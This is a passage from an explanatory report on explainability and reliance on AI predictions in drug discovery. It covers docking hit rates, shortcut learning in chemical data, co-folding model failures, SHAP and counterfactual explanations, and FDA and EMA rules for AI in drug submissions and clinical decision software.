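Suppose a model gives a molecule a score of 0.87 for activity against a protein involved in a disease. According to Henderson, in *Explainable AI in drug discovery*, a chemist can't act on that number alone, because it doesn't show which part of the molecule is responsible or what changing a ring would do. The chemist still has to decide whether to make and test the molecule. Making and testing it requires planning and carrying out the synthesis, purifying the product and running an assay, a standard laboratory test of whether the molecule affects the protein.

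If the molecule is inactive, the prediction was a false positive, and the team has spent synthesis and assay time that it could have used on a better molecule. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of three earlier searches that show how often this happens. The searches used docking, which fits each molecule into a protein's binding site on a computer and scores the fit with approximate physics.

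| Target protein | Molecules ranked | Tested in the laboratory | Active | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **σ₂ receptor** | 490 million | 506 | 201 | 305 |
| **AmpC β-lactamase** | 1.7 billion | 1,293 | 247 | 1,046 |
| **Dopamine D4 receptor** | 138 million | 541 | 205 | 336 |

About 72% of the tested molecules were inactive. Not all of these were false positives, because the researchers had deliberately included some molecules with mediocre or poor scores.

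If a team tests only high-scoring molecules, it will not find false negatives, which are good molecules that the model scores as poor. In the σ₂ search, nearly a million molecules went untested for every one tested in the laboratory. A team can estimate how many good molecules it is missing by testing a few low-scoring ones at random, although a small sample may contain none if good ones are rare.

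False negatives also arise when chemists use a model to remove suspect molecules from a library. In *Mitigating Molecular Aggregation in Drug Discovery With Predictive Insights From Explainable AI*, Sturm, Teufel and colleagues (2025) built a model to find molecules that clump together. The clumps can disrupt proteins indiscriminately, so an assay can show activity even though the molecule doesn't fit the target. The model was 82% accurate on a test set in which half of the molecules clumped. In public databases, an estimated 15% to 20% of molecules do.

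Suppose that 150 molecules in a library of 1,000 clump, and that the model is 82% accurate both for those that clump and for those that don't. It will flag 123 of the 150 that clump, but it will also wrongly flag 153 of the other 850. A chemist who discards every flagged molecule will throw away more usable molecules than clumping ones, and no later experiment will reveal the loss.

### How chemical data create shortcuts

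A chemist who relies on a high score assumes that the model has learned something about chemistry, but it may have learned a shortcut. Learning such a shortcut is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that audiences mistakenly believed could count.

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, illustrates the problem with a 2006 study of bitter compounds. The researchers described each molecule with a circular fingerprint, a list of the small groups of neighbouring atoms it contains. They then ranked these features by information gain, which measures how much knowing that a feature is present or absent reduces uncertainty about whether the compound is bitter:

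gain = H(all compounds) − [share with feature × H(with feature) + share without × H(without feature)]

Here H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the proportion of bitter compounds in the group. H is 1 when half of the compounds are bitter and 0 when all or none are.

Suppose that 50 of 100 compounds are bitter, and that a piece of a sugar ring appears in 30 of the bitter compounds and 5 of the non-bitter ones. The entropy, H, is 1 for the whole set, 0.59 for the 35 compounds with the feature and 0.89 for the other 65. The gain is 1 − (0.35 × 0.59 + 0.65 × 0.89), or about 0.21, which could easily put the feature near the top of the list.

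In the real study, pieces of sugar rings ranked among the top features. But many of the bitter compounds were natural products, and plants and other organisms often attach sugars to the molecules they make, so the sugar may only indicate that a compound came from nature. A chemist who took the ranking as an explanation might remove a sugar and find the molecule just as bitter, or trust a prediction that a synthetic drug without sugar wouldn't taste bitter. According to the article, some sugars do bind to bitter taste receptors, so the association isn't always wrong.

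Most chemical shortcuts are harder to spot. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for molecular design in pharmaceutical research*, Lamens and Bajorath (2026) point out that chemists tend to use their preferred reactions and make long series of similar molecules. If one series happened to work against a protein, a model can score well by recognising the series without learning what makes its molecules bind.

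Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, tested whether a model could identify the chemist behind a molecule from its structure alone. They trained the model on ChEMBL, a public database of published measurements, to predict which of 1,815 prolific authors had published each molecule. Its first guess was correct 27% of the time, and its top five guesses included a correct author 60% of the time. The corresponding figures for a baseline model that used only how common each author was were 0.03% and 0.15%.

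They then trained models to predict whether a molecule was active against a protein. One model received the name of the protein and the list of likely authors, but not the structure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the model received, besides the protein's name | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.517 |
| Likely authors | 0.652 |
| Structure | 0.656 |
| Likely authors and structure | 0.658 |

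Knowing the likely authors was almost as useful as knowing the structure. This is strong evidence that the shortcut exists in the data, but weaker evidence that ordinary models use it. The author guesses came from the structure, and Blevins and Quigley could recover much of the fingerprint from them, so the "author" model's input indirectly contained a good deal of chemical information. The structure model was also simple and performed poorly. A more direct test would be to train a model on molecules from some laboratories and measure how much worse it does on molecules from others.

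### Have structure-prediction models learned physics?

AlphaFold 3 and similar co-folding models predict the shape of a protein together with a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. Chemists use the ligand's predicted position, called its pose, to decide which parts of the ligand to change. They usually count a pose as correct if it differs from the experimental one by less than 2 ångströms on average, which is slightly more than the length of a typical carbon–carbon bond.

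Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four co-folding models by disrupting the binding site of CDK2, a human protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. They altered the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP and ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in place.

| Change to the binding site | Where the models put ATP | Simulated chance that ATP is bound |
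|---|---|---|
| None | In the right place | 61% |
| All 11 replaced with glycine, which has almost no side chain | All four kept it in much the same place | 42% |
| All 11 replaced with bulky phenylalanine | Two kept it fully inside the site, and the others still favoured the site | 0% |
| Each replaced with a very different amino acid | Still in the original site | 0% |

The glycine result is weaker evidence against the predictions than it looks, because ATP often stayed bound in the simulation too. The other two changes should have driven ATP out altogether, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

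Memorising CDK2, which was in the training data, can't fully explain the failure. Three of the four models also kept the ligand in place when Masters and colleagues altered MEK1, a protein complex absent from the training data, to disrupt binding. The researchers then made the same kinds of changes to 285 complexes and tested AlphaFold 3. After each kind of change, more than half of the poses it had originally predicted correctly stayed the same. This error was common even among predictions with high confidence scores. Among complexes scoring above 80, 42% to 52% kept the original pose after the changes, compared with 78% with the unaltered protein.

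A likely reason is that these models look up related proteins in a database. Changing 11 amino acids barely affects which relatives the search finds, so the model receives much the same information. But chemists seldom work with proteins this heavily altered. They mostly change the ligand, so the tests that changed the ligand are more relevant to them.

In one of these tests, Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel because it is also positively charged. Two models hardly moved the ligand even at the highest charge, and the other two moved it only partly. In another test, they added methyl groups to glucose, making it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. The simulated chance of binding was 91% for ordinary glucose, 81% with one methyl group and 6% with two. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the binding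 site after the first methyl group, which seems too early, while Boltz-1 still placed it near the site after the last. A chemist relying on these predicted positions could therefore keep a bad change or reject a harmless one.

A newer set of mutation tests, *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026), also reports predicted structures that stay the same when they should change, and failures of the confidence scores. Kim and colleagues published more favourable results in October 2026. They checked predictions against X-ray structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. The structures were still unpublished when developers trained the models. For the 489 structures clear enough to judge, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 predicted about 70% of the poses correctly, Boltz-2 53% and docking 40%.

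The models did about as well on ligands unlike any in their training data. They had an advantage with this protein, because up to 326 of the team's earlier molecules were already in public databases. AlphaFold 3 missed all 20 cases in which a loop of the protein swung open, yet it often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong. Kim and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models learn patterns of interaction rather than physics. Those patterns may be enough for a chemist improving a known series of molecules on a well-studied protein.

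A plausible pose doesn't mean that the molecule binds. When Kim and colleagues used the models to separate active from inactive molecules in the three docking searches, AlphaFold 3's confidence score was of little use:

| Target protein | AUROC, docking | AUROC, Boltz-2's predicted potency | AUROC, AlphaFold 3's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **σ₂ receptor** | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| **AmpC β-lactamase** | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
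| **Dopamine D4 receptor** | about 0.71 | about 0.71 | 0.46 |

The comparison somewhat favours docking, because docking had selected most of these molecules. AlphaFold 3's score is also designed to measure confidence in the predicted structure, not the strength of binding, so a chemist who takes a high score to mean that a molecule will bind is misreading it.

Lamens and Bajorath describe a language model that designs ligands for a given protein sequence. It reproduced known active compounds for proteins left out of its final training, but it still worked when researchers scrambled 40% to 50% of a protein's sequence, whichever parts they scrambled. The model was relying on similarity to its training examples and on memorised compounds. The researchers found this with control tests, without needing to explain any of its predictions.

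### Why chemists leave predictions unused

Lamens and Bajorath write that chemists rarely use black-box predictions to guide experiments, and probably won't make a candidate molecule if nobody can understand why the model chose it. This is their judgement as specialists who develop explanation methods, and they don't say how many predictions chemists reject. James Li of GondolaBio described an exception, in which chemists use AI to choose which molecules to pursue.

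Chemists who ignore most of a black-box model's predictions are under-relying on it only if they have rejected good molecules. Finding out whether they have would require testing the molecules they rejected, which they chose not to do.

*Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery* (Nahal, Heinonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how three experts rated 150 computer-generated molecules as possible ligands for the dopamine D2 receptor while seeing each molecule's predicted activity. One rejected many early suggestions because they looked too "odd" beside known active molecules. Another cared most about whether a chemist could make the molecule, and the third wanted a promising starting point that was stable and not too fat-soluble. The last two said they had no particular knowledge of the receptor.

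The experts may have been right to reject the odd molecules. The program that generated them was rewarded for high predicted activity, so it could have found structures whose activity the model overestimated. But a chemist who always rejects unfamiliar structures will never find a new class of drug. We can't tell whether the experts avoided the model's mistakes or missed useful molecules, because the study contains no laboratory results for the ones they rejected. Predicted activity was strongly associated with all three experts' ratings, so they didn't simply ignore the model. All three were also co-authors of the study, so they were not typical users.

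Chemists' reasoning can be opaque too. In a study by Kutchukian and colleagues, cited by Nahal and colleagues, medicinal chemists based their choices on only a few properties, and the properties they named did not always match the ones that influenced them. A chemist's objection to a molecule therefore needs testing as much as the model's recommendation does.

Scientists may also leave a model unused because they can't get it to run. Simkute, Luger and colleagues (2024), in *It is there, and you need it*, interviewed five AI developers and five doctoral researchers at a natural science research centre where few people used the available AI tools. The doctoral researchers struggled with installation, command lines and missing instructions. One called installing the software "absolute hell", and another had a large amount of unanalysed biological data.

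The developers had overestimated how much users knew about computing. They also described their tools in technical terms, while the researchers wanted to know what the tools could do for their projects. The interviews covered only one organisation and weren't specifically about drug discovery, but they suggest that when chemists ignore a model, a company should take the easy step of watching a chemist try to open it before adding explanations.

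### Why two SHAP charts can disagree about one molecule

To find out why a model scored a molecule highly, chemists most often use SHAP, usually with the features in the molecule's fingerprint as the inputs. For each atom, software adds up the SHAP values of all the features that include it, then colours the atom red if it counts towards the high score and blue if it counts against it.

Lamens and Bajorath show such maps, made with both KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP, for two active compounds that a neural network had classified correctly. For one compound, the two maps mostly matched. For the other, they differed on a ring called aminoisoxazole, which supported the prediction in the DeepSHAP map but opposed it in the KernelSHAP map. A chemist looking at the DeepSHAP map would keep the ring, while one looking at the KernelSHAP map might replace it.

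KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP estimate the same kind of quantity in different ways. KernelSHAP uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It replaces some of the molecule's features, records how the output changes, repeats this for many combinations and fits a simple formula to the results. DeepSHAP uses the network's internal structure, passing credit back from the output through the layers. Both methods involve approximations that can make their results differ, and random sampling can add further differences.

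Chemical data makes this worse. The methods generally treat features as independent, but fingerprint features overlap, and the fragments that make up a ring nearly always appear together. Filling in missing features can therefore create impossible molecules, just as it can create medically impossible patients. Researchers can restrict the calculation to combinations found in real data, but the calculation can then credit an irrelevant feature because that feature tends to appear with a relevant one.

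The disagreement extends beyond one compound. In *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, Lamens and Bajorath (2025) compared ways of calculating Shapley values for highly accurate predictions of activity against several targets and found little agreement between the resulting explanations. An accurate model can therefore come with an unreliable explanation, and a chemist has no reference answer to show which explanation is right.

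Maps drawn on a molecule also leave out part of the explanation. A model can raise a score because a feature is absent, but an absent feature has no atoms to colour. Suppose the average prediction is 0.30 and a molecule scores 0.87, a difference of 0.57. If the features it contains account for 0.32 of the difference and the features it lacks account for 0.25, the map leaves out 44% of the explanation without indicating that anything is missing.

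The absence of a feature can even be the main reason for a prediction. Lamens and Bajorath describe models that separated compounds active against two targets from compounds active against only one. The models detected certain structures in the dual-target compounds and classified molecules without those structures as single-target. A chemist could therefore look at every coloured atom in a compound classified as single-target and not find the reason for its classification.

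Language models for chemistry often come with attention maps, which use numerical weights to show how strongly the model linked different parts of its input and output. These weights are easy to obtain, but *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* advises treating them only as clues to investigate, because changing a heavily weighted part of the input may not change the prediction.

### Rules, counterfactual molecules and contrasts

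Other methods give chemists something easier to test than a coloured map. When Jiménez-Luna, Grisoni and Schneider published *Drug discovery with explainable artificial intelligence* in 2020, they knew of no drug-discovery studies that had used the three kinds described below. Chemists have since adapted all three.

| | Rule | Counterfactual molecule | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question it answers** | Which fragments are enough to keep the prediction? | What small change would reverse the prediction? | What makes the model choose this class over a particular alternative? |
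| **What a chemist can test** | Other molecules with the same fragments | The suggested molecule | Versions with different cores or side groups |
| **Main weakness** | Depends on how strict the rule has to be | There may be many, and each says little about the model overall | Covers only some of the features |

A rule might be that any compound containing a certain fragment is active. Its precision is the share of compounds with the fragment that the model predicts to be active, and its coverage is the share of all compounds that contain the fragment. If 40 of 200 compounds contain the fragment and the model predicts that 38 of them are active, the coverage is 20% and the precision is 95%. Precision measures agreement with the model's predictions rather than with laboratory results, so a rule about sugar rings could describe a bitterness model almost perfectly and still be wrong about taste.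 MolAnchor, a version of the method designed for chemistry, builds its rules from whole fragments that chemists recognise, whereas the general method can combine features that make no chemical sense together.

In one example from Lamens and Bajorath, a model correctly predicted that a compound would block a protein called VEGFR2. Replacing one chemical group produced a counterfactual molecule, for which the model predicted a different target protein. A chemist can make and test both compounds to see whether the real target changes too.

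A contrastive explanation shows why a model made one prediction instead of a specific alternative. In another example, the question is why a model predicts that a compound will bind several dopamine receptors instead of only one. The software swaps the compound's core and side groups for similar ones and records how far each swap moves the predicted probability towards the alternative. This suits a chemist who wants to keep most of a molecule but fix one property, such as an unwanted effect on a second receptor.

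I expect counterfactuals to be the most useful of these to a chemist without machine-learning training, because the explanation is itself a molecule to make. Sturm and colleagues started with clioquinol, a compound known to clump, and used their model to find similar molecules that it predicted would not. They made and tested one of these molecules, and it did not clump. This confirms one prediction but doesn't validate the method in general, because a single success could easily be luck.

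Another example shows how confusing a feature map can be. Two molecules differed only by a methyl group, and only the one with the methyl group clumped. The model classified both correctly, probably because both were in its training data, but its maps gave the methyl group little importance and highlighted different parts of the molecules' shared core. A chemist could learn more by comparing the two molecules than from either map.

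### An antibiotic search guided by explanations

The best-known positive case is a search for antibiotics that Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* recounts that they measured the antibiotic activity of 39,312 compounds and their toxicity to human cells, then used neural networks to predict both properties for 12,076,365 more. They made far more measurements themselves than many such projects do. *Artificial Intelligence as a Catalyst for Antimicrobial Discovery* (2026) describes the field's available datasets as small and imbalanced.

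For promising compounds, the researchers searched for a substructure that could explain the high predicted activity. They used these substructures to group the compounds into possible new classes and to help decide which to test. They tested 283 compounds, about one for every 43,000 predictions. Active compounds were more common in the classes identified this way. One class worked against drug-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) and reduced infections in mice.

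The explanations were useful here because the researchers used them to choose experiments, which they then ran. Finding the right substructure didn't establish how the compounds kill bacteria. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says there is "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the electrical and chemical gradient across the bacterial membrane, which bacteria need for energy, without substantially damaging human cell membranes.

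The team shared its findings with Phare Bio, a nonprofit Collins helped start, which planned to study the compounds' chemical properties and possible clinical use. Collins's laboratory also began designing more candidates. A compound that works in mice can still fail in people. The search is good evidence that explanations can help researchers find active compounds, but it hasn't yet shown that they lead to a medicine.

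### What to check before making the molecule

A chemist deciding about a molecule that a model has scored at 0.87 should first check whether it falls within the model's applicability domain, the range of molecules for which there is reason to trust the model. Similarity to the training molecules is commonly measured with the Tanimoto coefficient, which is the number of features two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If the molecule has 40 features, its nearest neighbour in the training data has 50, and they share 20, the coefficient is 20/(40 + 50 − 20), or 0.29. Kim and colleagues treat values below 0.35 as a sign of a different core structure and values around 0.25 as typical of unrelated molecules.

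Low similarity to the training data is a reason for caution, but it does not prove that a prediction is wrong. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicted the poses of unfamiliar Mac1 ligands well. A similarity cut-off that suits one task may not suit another, so the chemist should find out how the model has performed on other molecules that differ from its training data by a similar amount.

The next thing to check is how the developers split the data. Developers hold back some molecules to test the model, and if they choose these at random, near-copies will probably remain in the training set. Splitting by scaffold, or core structure, makes the test harder. Blevins and Quigley used scaffold splits and found that a molecule's likely authors could still be used to predict its activity, so they recommend also separating molecules by author or laboratory. Testing the model on molecules measured after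 training finished is closer to how the chemist will use it.

The model should then have to beat a simple baseline on the same test. Boltz-2's predictions of potency for 202 Mac1 ligands had a correlation of 0.6 with the measured values, but they were typically wrong by a factor of about 15, mostly because they overestimated potency. Assigning every compound the average potency would have given a typical error of a factor of about five. After Kim and colleagues corrected the predictions with a straight-line fit to the measurements, the typical error fell to a factor of about 3.5. The model could therefore help to rank compounds, but a chemist without measurements for that correction should not take its potency figures literally.

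A team can do these three checks once for each project, with help from a data scientist. A second explanation method is worth using only if the explanation will affect what the chemist makes next. If KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP give different attributions for a ring, the chemist can swap the ring on the computer and see how the model's score changes. This takes almost no effort and tests the model's behaviour directly. For a predicted protein structure, Masters and colleagues recommend looking for overlapping atoms and implausible charges, repeating the prediction with different random starting points, and running physical simulations before any critical decision.

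The last check is a discriminating experiment, whose result depends on which explanation is true. Suppose a chemist wants to know whether sugar rings make natural products bitter or are just a sign of where the compounds came from. The chemist can remove the sugar from a bitter compound. If the compound stays bitter, the sugar wasn't necessary. If the bitterness disappears, the sugar probably contributed, but removing it may also have changed the molecule's shape or solubility, so the chemist should repeat the test with several compounds. Tasting another bitter natural product with a sugar ring wouldn't help, because it would be bitter under either explanation.

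An experiment like this can settle whether the molecule works and whether a particular part of it is responsible. Even a faithful explanation of the model can't do that, because it describes what the model learned from its data. But the experiment can't show why the model made its prediction. If the molecule turns out to be active, the model may still have given it 0.87 because it resembled molecules from a laboratory that often studied that protein. To find out, researchers have to change the model's inputs or test the model on other laboratories' molecules.

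The chemist also has to check that the assay is measuring the right thing. Sturm and colleagues cite estimates that 80% to 95% of the hits from initial screening are artefacts, and clumping of the molecules is a major cause. A simple test is to repeat the assay with a little detergent, which breaks up clumps. If the activity disappears, the molecule was probably clumping, and the prediction's apparent success was a false positive.

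## What regulators require for drug submissions and clinical software

Regulators become involved when a model's output helps to show that a drug is safe or effective, or is given to a doctor as advice about a patient. They are generally not involved when a chemist follows a bad prediction in the laboratory, which mostly wastes the company's own time and money. For drugs, regulators want the company to show that the model is good enough for the particular job it is used for. In the United States, whether the FDA regulates clinical software depends partly on whether a professional could check the software's advice independently. Companies can use opaque models in both cases.

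### How two ratings make up a model's risk

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, from animal studies to manufacturing and monitoring after approval. It excludes drug discovery and models that only save effort, such as those that help write a submission.

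A company first defines the model's context of use, meaning the question the output helps to answer and the role it plays in answering it. It then rates two things:

- **Model influence** = how much weight the output carries beside the other evidence
- **Decision consequence** = how much harm a wrong decision could do, considering both how severe the harm would be and how likely

The FDA's model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence, and rises as either rating rises. In one of the FDA's examples, a camera system checks whether every vial of an injectable drug contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch by another method, so the model's influence is low and its overall risk is medium. An extra check like this can lower the influence rating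 but not the consequence rating, because the FDA wants companies to rate the consequence without considering how they use the model.

Opacity affects neither rating, so a logistic regression and a neural network that do the same job carry the same model risk. The FDA deals with opacity separately, by asking for a detailed account of how the developers built and tested the model. That account goes to the regulator, and the draft does not require the company to explain individual outputs to the trial staff who act on them.

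The guidance is still a draft, and it would not be binding even in its final form. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version in its entries up to 20 October 2026. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. Under an executive order, FDA web pages now call AI "super intelligence" (FDA, 2026), which may affect searches for a newer version.

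Companies still have good reason to follow the draft. The FDA dealt with more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The same reasoning appears in a finished guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree common standards. EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) covers computer models, including machine learning, that inform decisions about a drug. The FDA published the guideline as final guidance in June 2026, and it took effect in the EU on 23 July. Under M15, when one rating is high and the other low, the more important of the two may determine the model risk, and the company has to justify its choice.

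### The seven steps applied to a trial

In the FDA's other example, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose, although some turned out to be at low risk. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory results, so that it can send low-risk participants home. The FDA follows the example only as far as step 3, so the last column's entries for later steps are illustrations.

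| Step | What the company does | In the Drug A trial |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Defines the question | Which participants are at low risk and don't need to stay? |
| **2** | Defines the context of use | The model alone decides who goes home |
| **3** | Assesses the model risk | High influence and high consequence, so high risk |
| **4** | Plans how to show that the model is credible | Sets a target for missed reactions and chooses data from a separate trial |
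| **5** | Carries out the plan | Compares the predictions with who had the reaction |
| **6** | Reports the results and any departures from the plan | Explains, for instance, why it left out participants with missing blood results |
| **7** | Decides whether the model is adequate | Uses, changes or abandons it |

The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it before testing. It may ask for very little for a low-risk model but everything on its list for a high-risk one, including the inputs, model type, training data, performance with confidence intervals, and known limitations.

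If the results are not good enough at step 7, the company can bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously, add training data or safeguards, or choose a different modelling approach. It can also narrow or abandon the context of use.

The earlier trials are unusually good test data because everyone stayed in hospital, so the company knows what happened to the people the model would have sent home. But the model should predict the reaction itself, not deaths from it. Close monitoring may have saved the participants at greatest risk, so a model trained on deaths could rate them as safe, as the pneumonia model did with asthma patients.

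### What changes when the model is not the only check

Suppose the company now sends participants whom the model rates as low-risk home only if a blood test six hours after the dose is also normal. The reaction is as dangerous as before, so the decision consequence stays high. But the model's influence falls, so the model risk probably drops to medium, as it did for the vials.

The FDA sets no numerical targets, but hypothetical targets show how much the amount of evidence needed could change. Suppose the limit is 1 reaction per 1,000 people sent home. If none of *n* people the model rates as low-risk has the reaction, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. If it relied on the model alone, it would need about 3,000 such people to show that the limit is met.

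If the blood test catches 80% of the reactions that the model misses, a fifth of them still go undetected. The model can then miss up to 5 in 1,000, because 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001, and the company needs only about 600 people. The last column below instead shows the case if the reaction is brief nausea and 50 missed cases in 1,000 would be acceptable.

| | Model alone, dangerous reaction | Model and blood test, dangerous reaction | Model alone, brief nausea |
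|---|---|---|---|
| **Model influence** | High | Low or medium | High |
| **Decision consequence** | High | High | Low |
| **Model risk** | High | Probably medium | Probably medium |
| **Reactions the model may miss, per 1,000 sent home** | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| **Low-risk people needed, with no reactions among them** | 3,000 | 600 | 60 |

The company would also have to show that the second check catches 80% of the missed reactions. This is fairly easy for a blood test, whose result does not depend on what the model predicted. It is harder if the second check is a doctor. A doctor who examines participants without seeing the prediction might catch 80%, but one who has already read "low risk" might mostly follow the prediction and catch only 20%. The model would then have more influence than the company's submission indicated, and 4 in 1,000 people would have the reaction at home, four times the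 target.

The FDA's draft addresses this problem by recommending that, when a person is part of the process, the company evaluate how the person and the model perform together, not just the model. This is probably the draft's most useful recommendation for judging non-expert reliance, because following it properly means showing trial doctors some wrong predictions and counting how many they catch.

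### What European regulators add

On 14 January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, released ten joint principles. The FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* lists them, including human-centric design, a clear context of use, risk-based performance assessment, and clear, essential information. The law firm McGuireWoods describes the principles as high-level and not formal guidance, though it expects them to shape later rules. The principles are too general to settle whether a trial doctor needs an explanation of a particular output.

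The EMA took a clearer position on opacity in a 2024 reflection paper on AI across the life of a medicine. It preferred interpretable models and accepted black boxes when developers could show that interpretable ones performed less well. This is a mild version of Rudin's argument, and it usefully makes developers responsible for justifying an opaque model. The EMA also encouraged developers of opaque models to use explanation methods such as SHAP. SHAP charts can help an assessor find suspicious inputs, but they are weak evidence that the model is right.

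The EU's draft Annex 22 is more specific, but it applies only to manufacturing. The European Commission published it for consultation in July 2025 as an addition to the good manufacturing practice rules. For tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allowed only models that stop learning once in use and always give the same output for the same input. It ruled out large language models for these tasks.

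Under the draft, a manufacturer testing such a model would record which features contributed to each decision, for example with SHAP, LIME or a heat map. A reviewer would then check whether those features were appropriate before approving the test results. Suppose a camera system rejects cracked vials. If the heat maps highlight lamp reflections instead of the cracks, the reviewer can keep the model out of use. This use of explanations is sensible because the reviewer has time to look at many of them and can examine the vials.

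Under the draft, manufacturers should also log a confidence score for each prediction during testing, where applicable, and set a threshold. If the score is very low, they should consider having the model return "undecided" so that a person can inspect the vial. This helps only if the model gives lower scores to its wrong predictions, and the neural network in the MHRA's exercise gave its false alarm a very high score. A manufacturer should therefore check how often the model is wrong at each confidence level before choosing a threshold.

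### The US test of independent review

For clinical software, American law starts from a different question. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 takes some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device, which means that the FDA does not review it as one. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
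2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion is the independent-review test. A product that fails it is a device and usually has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, but failing does not bar it from the market. The test therefore does not require medical AI to be explainable, although people sometimes read it that way. A company can sell an opaque model that reads X-rays if the model meets the device requirements. No explanation would exempt the model from them, because it analyses images.

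The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance document dated 29 January 2026. To pass the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give professionals the following information in plain language:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, why they matter and how good the data must be
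- how the developers built and tested it, with enough about the data and results for professionals to judge whether it suits their own patients
- facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, including any missing or unexpected inputs

The FDA wants this background even if the software is complex or proprietary. To avoid overloading users, it also wants developers to put the information that matters most to the decision first and make the rest available on request. This closely resembles the summary screen the AI Airlock participants proposed.

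The FDA gives two examples of programs it would regulate as devices because they don't show doctors enough of the basis for their recommendations. One program suggests what to do after a patient's annual mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published summary results, but they don't adequately disclose which facts it takes from the patient's record, how the cases were divided among sites and ethnic groups, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The other program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It discloses its inputs, but doctors cannot read the full studies or see which of them best match the patient.

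The mammogram example also shows how an opaque model might escape device regulation. The developer could disclose the inputs and the data, then add a list of the variables that most influenced each recommendation, perhaps using SHAP. The guidance includes no test of whether such a list is faithful to the model, and it doesn't require evidence that doctors who see the list catch more mistakes, although the FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability. Explanations of this kind have often failed to help clinicians reject wrong advice.

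### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can pass the independent-review test, because professionals are unlikely to have time for the review. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. It lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as one example of a device. On that reading, tools that work like Sepsis Watch or Epic's sepsis model are devices, no matter how clear their explanations are.

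The 2026 revision made other decision support easier to sell without review. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued it without asking for public comment, which is unusual when changes are more than minor. Software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options still generally fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules. The table gives some of the FDA's examples.

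| The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | The FDA still regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |
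| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

The first version, issued on 6 January, was confusing about urgency. The FDA had removed most of the language on time-critical decisions from the third criterion, but an article in the National Law Review pointed out that some of it remained. The FDA deleted the rest in the version of 29 January. In a March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed that urgency still counts under the fourth criterion.

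The guidance doesn't explain how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate. A model that wrongly rules out a rare disease would make the common diagnosis look like the only reasonable one. Lists leave more room for judgement, but a doctor can follow the top item as uncritically as a single answer, and it isn't clear that lists lead to better decisions. In Sivaraman and colleagues' 2026 experiment, physicians who saw a list of options to consider chose one of the best sepsis treatments no more often than those who saw a single recommendation.

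The exemption applies only to software for health professionals, including nurses, pharmacists and technologists as well as doctors. Software that gives such recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, though under other policies the FDA does not enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

### Source attributes in health records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, a US government office that certifies electronic health-record systems, adopted a separate rule on predictive tools (ONC, 2024). Developers who supply these tools as part of certified systems must describe them to users by disclosing "source attributes", often called a model card.

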